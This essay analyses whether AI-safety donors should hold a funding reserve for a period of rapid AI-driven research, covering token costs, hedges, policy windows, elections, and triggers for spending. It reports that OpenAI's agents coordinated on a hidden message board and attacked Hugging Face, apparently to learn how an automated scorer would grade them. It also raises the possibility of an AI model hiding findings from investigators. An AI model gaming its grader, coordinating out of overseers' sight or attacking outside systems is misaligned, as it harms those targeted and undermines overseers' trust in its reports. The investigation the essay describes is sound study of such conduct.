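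Honest mistakes could be harder to catch. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even if AI systems don't sabotage their work, automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. This is because the research includes many vague tasks that people struggle to supervise. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made the next system safe. A donor who paid for ten times as much of this research might mainly add to that false confidence.

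Checking has fallen behind even in mathematics, which should be one of the easiest fields to check because the programming language Lean lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Hindustan Times described a study in which a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean proof is probably sound. Safety research has no equivalent of Lean for most of its questions, so a reserve would have to pay for human reviewers, who would be scarce, as well as tokens.

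### What $1 billion would buy

At $20 per million output tokens, Argon's later price, $1 billion buys 50 trillion tokens. If one copy of a model generates 50 tokens a second, that is enough to run about 32,000 copies continuously for a year. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, $1 billion would run about 28,500 agents for the same time.

This leaves out the cost of what the model reads. If an agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, at $4 per million tokens read, input would cost $40 for every $20 spent on output, and the budget would cover about 17 trillion output tokens. Google now gives a 95 per cent discount on input stored from earlier requests. If that discount applied to everything the agent read, the budget would cover about 45 trillion output tokens.

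Running many copies of an AI system does not make a long chain of reasoning much shorter. Cotra pointed out that a deep theoretical problem may need several insights, each building on the last. A hundred AI systems might find the first one sooner, but they would all have to work from it to find the second. A donor with 32,000 copies should therefore spread them over many separate problems, such as checking different pieces of software for security holes.

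If the price rises tenfold, to $200 per million tokens, a donor who kept the $1 billion in cash could buy 5 trillion tokens, a tenth as many as before. If half the money had been in assets that rose fivefold, the donor would have $3 billion and could buy 15 trillion tokens, three-tenths of the original amount. In general, if a share h of the reserve is in assets that multiply a-fold while the price of AI labour multiplies p-fold, the reserve keeps (1 − h + h·a) / p of its original buying power.

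| What happens | All cash | Half in AI-linked assets | All in AI-linked assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises tenfold, assets rise fivefold | 5 trillion | 15 trillion | 25 trillion |
| Price rises tenfold, assets halve | 5 trillion | 3.75 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Price stays the same, assets halve | 50 trillion | 37.5 trillion | 25 trillion |
| Price halves, assets halve | 100 trillion | 75 trillion | 50 trillion |

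The hedge works like insurance. It pays out when AI labour becomes expensive, but when AI labour stays cheap, as in the last two rows, the donor gets a quarter or half fewer tokens than cash would have bought. The second row is the exception, because the investment loses money even though tokens cost more.

### Ways to hedge

The simplest hedge Cotra suggests is to own shares in Nvidia or other listed companies that gain from demand for AI. A foundation can buy them today and sell them quickly. However, share prices follow expected profits, which can move differently from the cost of computing. If a war stopped the chip factories in Taiwan, for example, computing time would become much more expensive while Nvidia might have little to sell. Shares also wouldn't help if a company refused to sell its model at any price.

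Owning the chips themselves is a closer hedge. In Cotra's most extreme version, a foundation would rent its chips to commercial customers in normal times and take them back for AI labour in crunch time. The rental contracts would have to let it reclaim the chips at short notice, which would probably lower the rent. Chips also go out of date as better ones arrive, so a foundation that bought six years too early might own hardware that few people wanted.

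The larger problem is getting the latest model onto the chips. A leading company is unlikely to give a foundation a copy of its most valuable secret, so the donor would need a special deal or an older, openly available model. Owned chips would still be useful for experiments. Each method in Chen and colleagues' study needed its own half-hour of training, and a donor could do that training on its own chips while paying a company to run the models behind the agents.

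Only one of these hedges, an access agreement signed in advance, deals directly with a refusal to sell. A company could promise a donor a certain amount of work from its best models, including unreleased ones. Wiblin thought companies might welcome a prepared plan for using their AI to protect society. Cotra was less sure, because companies might prefer to use it to gain power or make products that customers will pay for.

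A company's promise to sell AI labour or compute at a price agreed in advance would be weakest when the donor needed it most. If compute became ten times more valuable, the company would lose a lot of money by keeping the promise, and a lawsuit could easily outlast the window. The company might also have a good reason to delay, since an unreleased model may not have passed its safety tests, or a government may have restricted its use. A donor could reduce the risk by signing with several companies while they are still competing for customers, and by agreeing to pay the market price in return for a guaranteed place in the queue. The donor would then still need shares or chips to pay that price.

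## Policy windows and emergency research

A reserve might also pay for political work and emergency research. Both depend on openings that others create, such as the one in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and hearings, state laws, an agreement on talks between the United States and China, and a White House accord with AI companies followed over the next three months. Looking at who managed to act in those months, and when they had received their money, is a reasonable way to test what a reserve could have added.

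### What a policy window is

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he asked why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. He described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, a disaster or an alarming statistic convinces officials that something needs fixing. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants one. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and changes of officeholder. A window opens when somebody can connect a recognised problem to a ready proposal while politicians are willing to act. It usually closes quickly, because attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough.

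Kingdon called the people who make this connection policy entrepreneurs. They usually write their proposal before the window opens, spend years getting officials used to it, and then wait for a problem that it seems to solve.

Before a policy window opens, donors can pay to develop a proposal and build the reputation of the people behind it. During the window, they can pay for briefings, legal drafting, polling, advertising and travel. This later spending is worth much more if somebody has already paid for the early work.

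### Who responded to the attack

The earliest responses came from people who already had jobs and budgets. At a hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the federal government and its National Laboratories must lead the testing of frontier models. The hearing was about AI and telecommunications networks, so she was probably using an event planned for another purpose.

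Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, demanded an immediate congressional investigation. FedScoop reported that dozens of public interest groups, progressive organisations and academics were behind it. On the same day, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Industry moved just as fast. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools, which Platformer thought was mostly a lobbying effort. The alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. A foundation with a billion dollars set aside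 for AI labour might also have been unable to use the American models for cyber defence that week.

California's new laws show how much depends on the policy stream. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. California lawmakers generally have to introduce bills by February, so a proposal first drafted in response to the attack would normally have had to wait until the next year. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that neither of the bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed requires a "kill switch", although a bill he vetoed two years earlier did. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, still wants federal law to require one. The kill switch proposal was ready and the problem was obvious, but the political support was missing.

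The White House preferred voluntary measures. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China, according to Axios. Political leaders and company executives settled the terms of both agreements, which left outside donors few obvious ways to influence them at short notice.

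Nobody has pointed to a grant made after the attack that changed any of these outcomes, although money was entering the field. Manifund's table of funders shows Coefficient Giving donating $409 million in 2025 and expecting to donate $1 billion in 2026, while the OpenAI Foundation goes from nothing to $250 million. But the largest new fortunes were still tied up in shares, and The Next Web pointed out that Berger's projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings.

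Supporters of a reserve can fairly object that this is a weak test, because no donor is known to have been holding money for such a moment. A donor with a reserve could have backed a campaign for compulsory reporting of AI incidents. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no industry standard or authority requires companies to track and report these incidents. But a federal law would have needed 60 votes in the Senate and the agreement of a president who favoured voluntary measures. A few weeks of well-funded lobbying would probably not have secured either.

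Democrats then won control of Congress in November, in an election whose date everyone knew in advance. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes several Democrats who want to use their new committee powers against technology companies. A donor who wants those committees to consider a particular bill should pay people to write it before the new Congress meets in January.

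### Elections

Donors know the date of an election years ahead, so elections are a poor reason to hold money for an unpredictable crunch time. Elections could still use a great deal of money, though. Carol N expects donors to spend much more in 2028 than the $20 billion she expected for 2026. She thinks it would be extremely valuable to have wise leaders running the American government during an intelligence explosion.

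Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates, did most of the AI-focused spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Together that is about 0.6 per cent of $20 billion, so Carol N is right that there was room for more.

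It is much less clear that more money would have worked. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 won. Leading the Future backed 48, and at least 41 won, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, concluded that most of the money that crypto and AI groups together spent in competitive races had backed losers. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the largest AI bet of the general election also failed. Leading the Future and its allies had spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

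The most expensive contest was a June primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost his bid for a congressional nomination. NDTV Profit reported that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. (Sledge counted $21.3 million for the two networks together.) In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent about a tenth as much as Public First had spent on Bores to support Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI and narrowly won her March primary. Two races are too few to establish a rule, but these don't support the idea that results rise in step with spending.

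Heavy spending can also turn people against the spender. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. In an NBC exit poll on election day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. According to NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than pro-AI money. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

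In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) traced much of the anger at AI to data centres. That anger helped candidates who wanted stricter rules whether or not Public First paid for their advertisements, so its better results are weak evidence that its money worked. Donors on the safety side could also face a backlash, because an opponent could easily describe someone who got rich from Anthropic shares as another AI billionaire buying a seat.

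The election calendar makes late money even less useful. By Sledge's count, the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. A donor who held a reserve until the agents attacked Hugging Face would have missed both the Foushee and Bores races.

Suppose a twelve-month crunch time is equally likely to begin at any point, and a donor needs at least three months to campaign. New members of Congress take their seats about two months after an election. The crunch time would therefore have to begin between three and ten months before polling day for the donor to have time to campaign and the winners to take office before it ends. Congressional elections happen every 24 months, so the chance of this is about 29 per cent. For a presidential election, it is about 15 per cent. The threat of spending might influence sitting politicians sooner, but only if they believe the donor will still be active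 at the next election.

American charities may not legally support candidates, so money in a private foundation or a donor-advised fund can't pay for a campaign. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money was not used for elections. A donor who wants to spend on the 2028 election has to keep that money outside the charitable reserve and give up the tax deduction.

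### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The best recent example of emergency research is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Hjalmar Wijk works at METR, and Ajeya Cotra had moved there by then. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist and, according to the version of the report on METR's site, took part as a contractor to METR.

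The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' secret message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. From this they worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work.

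The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The agreement covered seven questions and left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

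The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which they valued at about $400,000. A donor could have paid for that use, making them slightly more independent. But only OpenAI could raise the limits on how fast they could use the model, and it did so at their request.

The investigation relied on years of earlier funding. Twenty-one months before the attack, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant for testing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot study of misbehaving agents inside AI companies, including OpenAI, that METR also ran before the attack. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions the investigation in describing Redwood's work, and says that Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million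 for Redwood over the next two years. That money will mostly help with future incidents.

METR also had a proposal ready, much like one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. It had already published an outline of what an independent investigation should ask, and six of the seven questions OpenAI accepted closely matched that outline.

Wijk and colleagues do not mention any delay caused by a lack of money. The delays they describe came from negotiating access and finding out which data they needed. A shortage of trained people probably did more harm. More than a thousand long transcripts were too many for three investigators to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Cotra told Patel that the investigators' methods would have failed if the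 model had been hiding the worst findings. More investigators might have caught more of these problems, but a donor would have had to pay for their training well before July.

Working relationships with companies also take time to build, and they can influence how researchers report their findings. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about the report, although they stand by its conclusions. A new, well-funded group would have had less to lose, but OpenAI might never have let it in.

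### Steps that money cannot run side by side

The time a project takes can be written as

T = S + W / n

where S is the time needed for steps that must follow one another, W is the work that can be divided, and n is the number of teams. With S at 4 months and W at 20, one team needs 24 months and ten teams need 6. A thousand teams still need just over 4. The first tenfold increase in the budget saves 18 months, and the next hundredfold increase saves less than two.

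Research often has a large S because people don't know what to ask next until they have answered an earlier question. On their first visit to OpenAI, the investigators could not tell how complete their data was. On the second, they traced random messages back to the agents that had written them and found that their transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the agents on the message board. OpenAI then searched more broadly, and Cotra said the investigators only understood the agents' large joint projects on the third visit, once they had the fuller data. Ten more analysts in July would have got through the incomplete data faster and might have noticed the gap sooner, but they would still have had to find it before OpenAI could fill it.

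Negotiations between governments have the same structure. Each side has to agree on its own position, hear the other's, and consult at home again before replying. When Washington announced the dialogue with China in September, the next exchange was due by November. At one round every two months, a twelve-month window allows six rounds. A donor can pay for experts to meet between rounds or for AI systems to draft a hundred versions of a clause. Both might make each round more productive, but neither can make a government answer sooner than it wants to.

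In physical production, a donor can use early money to build capacity and the reserve to pay for materials and wages. Suppose a factory line for respirators takes six months to build and certify, and then makes 10 million a month. A donor who orders ten lines at the start of a twelve-month window gets 600 million respirators, all in the second half. If the donor had paid for the lines beforehand and left them idle until the window opened, they would make 1.2 billion in the same twelve months.

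For most of the work described here, early money should pay for the steps in S, such as training investigators, drafting legislation and building the factory line. Late money is useful for the work in W if somebody has already done the rest. It could pay for computing time to analyse a large data leak, temporary staff for an existing policy team, or legal advice during a week of negotiations. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in many cases people should specialise now in whatever will be hardest for AI systems in crunch time.

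None of this needs a very large reserve, except possibly physical production. If each investigation cost $5 million in total, more than ten times the value of the computing credits used in the Hugging Face case, a donor with $10 billion could fund ten a year for $50 million, or 0.5% of that money. Policy teams could use more, but they too can absorb only a limited amount in a few months. A donor who wants to hold back billions therefore has to justify most of that reserve by what AI labour will be able to do.

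## Whether a donor could tell that the window had opened

A donor who saves for AI labour has to notice when AI has largely automated AI research, and notice early enough to spend the money. The 60 per cent chance of noticing used in the break-even condition was only a placeholder. The events of 2026 offer a rough check. Several AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing, and people drew different conclusions from the same figures.

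### Why the window could open unseen

A few companies hold most of the evidence. A company usually publishes test scores when it releases a model, so that is when outsiders learn how capable it is. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the danger could begin earlier, because a company with an agent good enough at AI research could use it privately to make much faster progress. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described how rarely outsiders get to see this work. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the second half of 2026, it saw scores for three models that were better than any the public had seen.

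Some information would leak. Cotra thinks uneasy employees might well talk, but that rumours at San Francisco parties can't move officials in Washington, London or Brussels the way an undisputed public fact can. Donors spending their own money could act on a rumour more easily than officials, because they don't need to prove it to anyone. A foundation with a board would find that harder.

The problem with published test scores is that they quickly stop being useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models now reach top scores within months on tests that designers had expected to stay hard for years. After that, a slightly better model and a far better one get the same score.

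Experts also disagree about what the evidence means. Wiblin pointed out that forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth run from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to more than 1,000 per cent a year. Cotra thinks the disagreement lasts because each camp can explain the other's mistakes. People who expect slow change have seen many predicted revolutions fail to show up in growth figures, while those who expect fast change think the others assume bottlenecks without checking how serious they are.

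New evidence can easily fit both views. Toner, Beers and colleagues note in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that some observers take AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming. The UK's AI Security Institute looked at the same trend in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, and said that progress could slow down as well as speed up. A donor who waits for the experts to agree could easily miss the window.

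### The argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) argued that agreement would never come in time. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10 per cent did.

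Groups made up entirely of real participants also did badly. If each of three students had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups.

Yudkowsky attributes this to a fear of looking foolish. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it creates common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but none that would create this common knowledge.

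A donor might not be able to tell that the window had opened, partly because progress depends on the people who know most, while nearly everyone else judges by what they know. Even the leading experts can be wrong. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later.

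Another reason is that AI tends to reach a milestone early when people have overestimated how hard it is. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned mostly that chess was easier than it looked, and only a little about progress in AI. Sceptics can explain away almost any achievement this way, often correctly. According to the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has passed many of the proposed alarms, including chess and Go, and most people still didn't conclude that AGI was close.

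MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's warning that people who won't act without an alarm will at best act too late to help much, and on average won't act until it is essentially over.

In the most detailed reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) argued that even literal fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang and the person sitting among calm actors still stayed put. Grace thinks alarms of Yudkowsky's kind are rare for any risk. People dealt with dangers such as the hole in the ozone layer as evidence built up, discussion grew, and a few individuals accepted the embarrassment of speaking early.

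A commenter answered that the lack of alarms is the problem, and pointed to the world's response to COVID-19. Grace's gradual process does work, but it can take much longer than a twelve-month window. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later, in 1987.

Still, a donor doesn't need common knowledge to buy AI labour. One person can decide in advance which ambiguous signs are enough and act on them while everyone else is still arguing. A foundation's board is more like the students in the smoky room. A written trigger could help it as Grace thinks real alarms often do, by giving cautious people a reason to act without looking frightened. Policy work is different, because an agreement to slow AI development would require convincing many other people at the same time.

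### Cotra's indicators, from weak to strong

Cotra said the easiest evidence to collect, the benchmark scores that companies publish with new models, is also the least informative. She would prefer each company to report its best internal scores every three months, whether or not it had released anything. Outsiders would then know about unreleased models, but the tests would still saturate. Even a perfect score on every test available in October 2025, when she spoke, would not have convinced her that a model could take over the world.

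Figures on how companies use AI are more informative. Chief executives often announce what share of their code AI writes. Cotra wants them to publish the share of changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews, which would be more useful because having people approve every change limits how fast the work can go.

Suppose people do half of the work on a project and AI does the other half ten times as fast as people could. Then the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. If people do a tenth of the work, it goes 5.3 times as fast, and giving AI that last tenth nearly doubles the speed, to ten times.

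The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Google has published the closest figure to the one Cotra wants. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 per cent of code changes involve very little human interaction. The second figure suggests that automation has some way to go, though a donor watching only the first would think it was nearly finished.

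Staff surveys are easy to run, but their results are hard to trust. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which had relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was small, asked questions that were too coarse and provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

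The strongest indicator is the measured speed of research. Cotra said that a company that notices it is finding insights faster than before should definitely sound the alarm. This indicator comes late because AI must first take over the work, the work must produce better methods, and those methods must produce enough good results to stand out from ordinary variation.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough estimate of the delay. The best models gained about 15.5 points a year on it before 2026. If that pace doubled, scores would rise above the old trend by 15.5 points a year. An observer who wanted a gap of 6 points before ruling out chance would wait between four and five months. By then, AI would have made progress that used to take about nine months, and the observer would still have to get the data and publish the result.

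Companies also have reasons to hide this measure. Cotra said that reporting fast progress would attract imitators, while reporting slow progress would embarrass a company in front of investors. Companies could send their figures to a third party that published an industry average, but there are so few of them that people might guess each company's numbers.

Funding better indicators would be a cheap way for donors to prepare. In late 2023 Cotra invited proposals for new agent benchmarks and, separately, for other kinds of evidence such as surveys and controlled trials. Many researchers applied to build benchmarks, but there was much less interest in the other kinds of evidence, which a donor with a reserve would need most.

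### What the disclosure laws would reveal

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Cotra described both as mainly transparency laws, with whistleblower protections as an important support.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including how they manage risks from using their models internally, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

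The quarterly summaries come closest to what a donor wants to know, but they go to a state office, and California exempts them from public records requests. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how much of their research AI does or how fast that research is going, and New York's rules on safety plans and incidents do not cover this either. If research speed doubled, that would not count as an incident, because it harms nobody by itself. SB 53 protects employees who take serious concerns to managers or the authorities, so a donor would hear of those concerns only if somebody then acted publicly.

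Cotra doubts that private reporting to government would be enough even for the government, because an office of ten or even fifty people would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly and get others to listen. She would rather the data were public, so that a well-known sceptic such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan could examine it and perhaps change his mind.

The frameworks published under these laws show which thresholds each company has set for itself, and a donor can use those thresholds as triggers. Beyond that, donors depend on what companies choose to publish.

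### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic published the most detailed measure, its R&D Automation Index, in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, meaning that AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. None had reached AL5.

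Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and said it had used its own models to rate the work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to keep publishing the figures and to bring in outside evaluators. Campbell (2026) adds in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic designed its measurements so other laboratories could repeat them, though for now the industry only regulates itself.

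OpenAI followed with its own figures on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for inference systems.

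OpenAI also asked 28 of its researchers to choose between its latest internal model and a mid-career human engineer working with a 2024 model, and 27 preferred the latest model. The question closely resembles the "High" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which a model reaches if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High. If so, a donor who had planned to start spending when a model reached that level would have acted on a rating that a small staff poll could help decide.

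Other evidence suggests that crunch time had not begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but falls well short at choosing goals. The OpenAI researchers who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. Researchers who worked on other parts of that model still credited people with every idea they named.

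Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also quotes the company's August risk report, which found that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the doubling point, when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

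METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company checking the claim. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, on abilities that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version.

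Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* gives the central estimate more exactly as 1.9 times, starting in October 2025. METR was confident that the cause was not more computing power for training. It also said that AI could not yet make extremely important contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

### Two triggers applied to this record

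At the start of 2026, two hypothetical donors with $1 billion each wrote down what would trigger their spending. One will start when AI leads a quarter of the research at a top laboratory. The other will wait for a sustained doubling in the speed of that research.

The quarter-share trigger fired on 17 September, when Anthropic published its index. A donor using it who planned to spend evenly over twelve months would have spent about $200 million by the end of November. The money would have bought useful work mainly on problems where progress could be clearly scored. If the real window opened in 2028, the donor would have nothing left for it.

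Anthropic's figure passed the threshold by only one percentage point, but the small margin hardly affects the timing. The share had risen by about four points a month on average since February, so an error of five points would have moved the date by only about a month. Whether "leads" is the right measure matters more, because a person still supervises this work, and the calculation about review shows how much that person can slow it down.

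The doubling trigger is harder to apply, because the answer depends on how the donor worded it.

| Wording of the doubling trigger | Record at the end of November 2026 | Fired? |
|---|---|---|
| The company says that AI has doubled its research speed | Anthropic said in August that it had not | No |
| Outside evaluators' best estimate is that total progress has doubled | METR's estimate is 1.9 times | Narrowly no |
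| Outside evaluators' best estimate is that AI alone has doubled it | About 1.7 times on METR's figures | No |
| Outside evaluators cannot rule out a doubling | METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times | Yes |
| A combined benchmark index is rising at least twice as fast | 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on the starting point | Unclear |

The 1.7 in the third row is based on the assumption that AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. On the same assumption, AI alone would have doubled the old pace of progress only once total progress reached 2.25 times that pace.

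The last row comes from *Over eight months of progress in two*, which discusses Anthropic's own estimates on the Epoch index. If the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. If it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. The larger figure depends heavily on the jump to Claude Mythos Preview, which followed only two months later. A donor could get either answer from the same chart, so the trigger should specify in advance the starting point and the minimum length of time.

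Under the stricter wordings, the donor waiting for a doubling would still have had the whole $1 billion at the end of November. Waiting seems right so far, because AI had not largely automated AI research. People still set the priorities, as AISI noted, and nobody was reporting work at AL5. By this measure, the quarter-share trigger fired early.

However, the doubling trigger may come too late. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, and the public learned its size about a year later. If that acceleration had started a twelve-month window, a donor waiting for an outside estimate would have missed nearly all of it. METR also found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress over the next year.

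### Comparing a false alarm with a missed one

A donor who responds to a false alarm still gets something for the money, but one who misses the window may get nothing or a great deal, depending on what the leftover money can do. The following made-up numbers show how this affects the choice of trigger.

Suppose a dollar spent in the window does four times as much good as one in an ordinary grant, and a dollar spent on a false alarm does as much good as one in an ordinary grant. A donor who ignores a false alarm keeps the money and has an even chance of catching the real window later.

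For a donor who shares Cotra's main aim of avoiding a takeover, money left after the window is worth roughly nothing. Holding the money through a false alarm is therefore worth 2 per dollar, half of 4. Spending is better once the chance that the window is really open passes 20 per cent. If rushed spending on a false alarm did only half as much good as an ordinary grant, the threshold would rise to about 27 per cent.

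A donor who agrees with Will MacAskill might expect leftover money to do 2 units of good per dollar. Ignoring a false alarm is then worth 3 units per dollar, the average of 4 and 2. This donor should wait to spend until the chance that the window has opened passes 50 per cent.

These thresholds require signals of different reliability. Suppose both donors start with a 5 per cent chance that the window is opening in a given quarter. A sign that appears nine times in ten when the window is opening, and one time in five when it is not, raises that chance to 19 per cent, almost enough for the first donor. The second donor needs a sign that appears only about one time in twenty when the window is not opening, which raises the chance to 49 per cent.

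So a donor whose main aim is to prevent a takeover has good reason to use an early, unreliable trigger like the quarter share, while MacAskill's kind of donor can wait for something closer to a measured doubling. This comparison assumes that waiting means missing the whole window. In practice a donor could wait two months for better evidence and miss only part of the window, although hesitating after a signal has its own drawbacks.

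### Forecasting panels

Both kinds of donor need an estimate of the chance that the window is open, which a panel of forecasters could supply. Cotra is enthusiastic about the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys one or two hundred AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) about the next six months, year and five years. Questions range from benchmark scores to whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. Cotra thinks regular predictions, tied to each person's wider view and checked later, may be the most flexible tool available.

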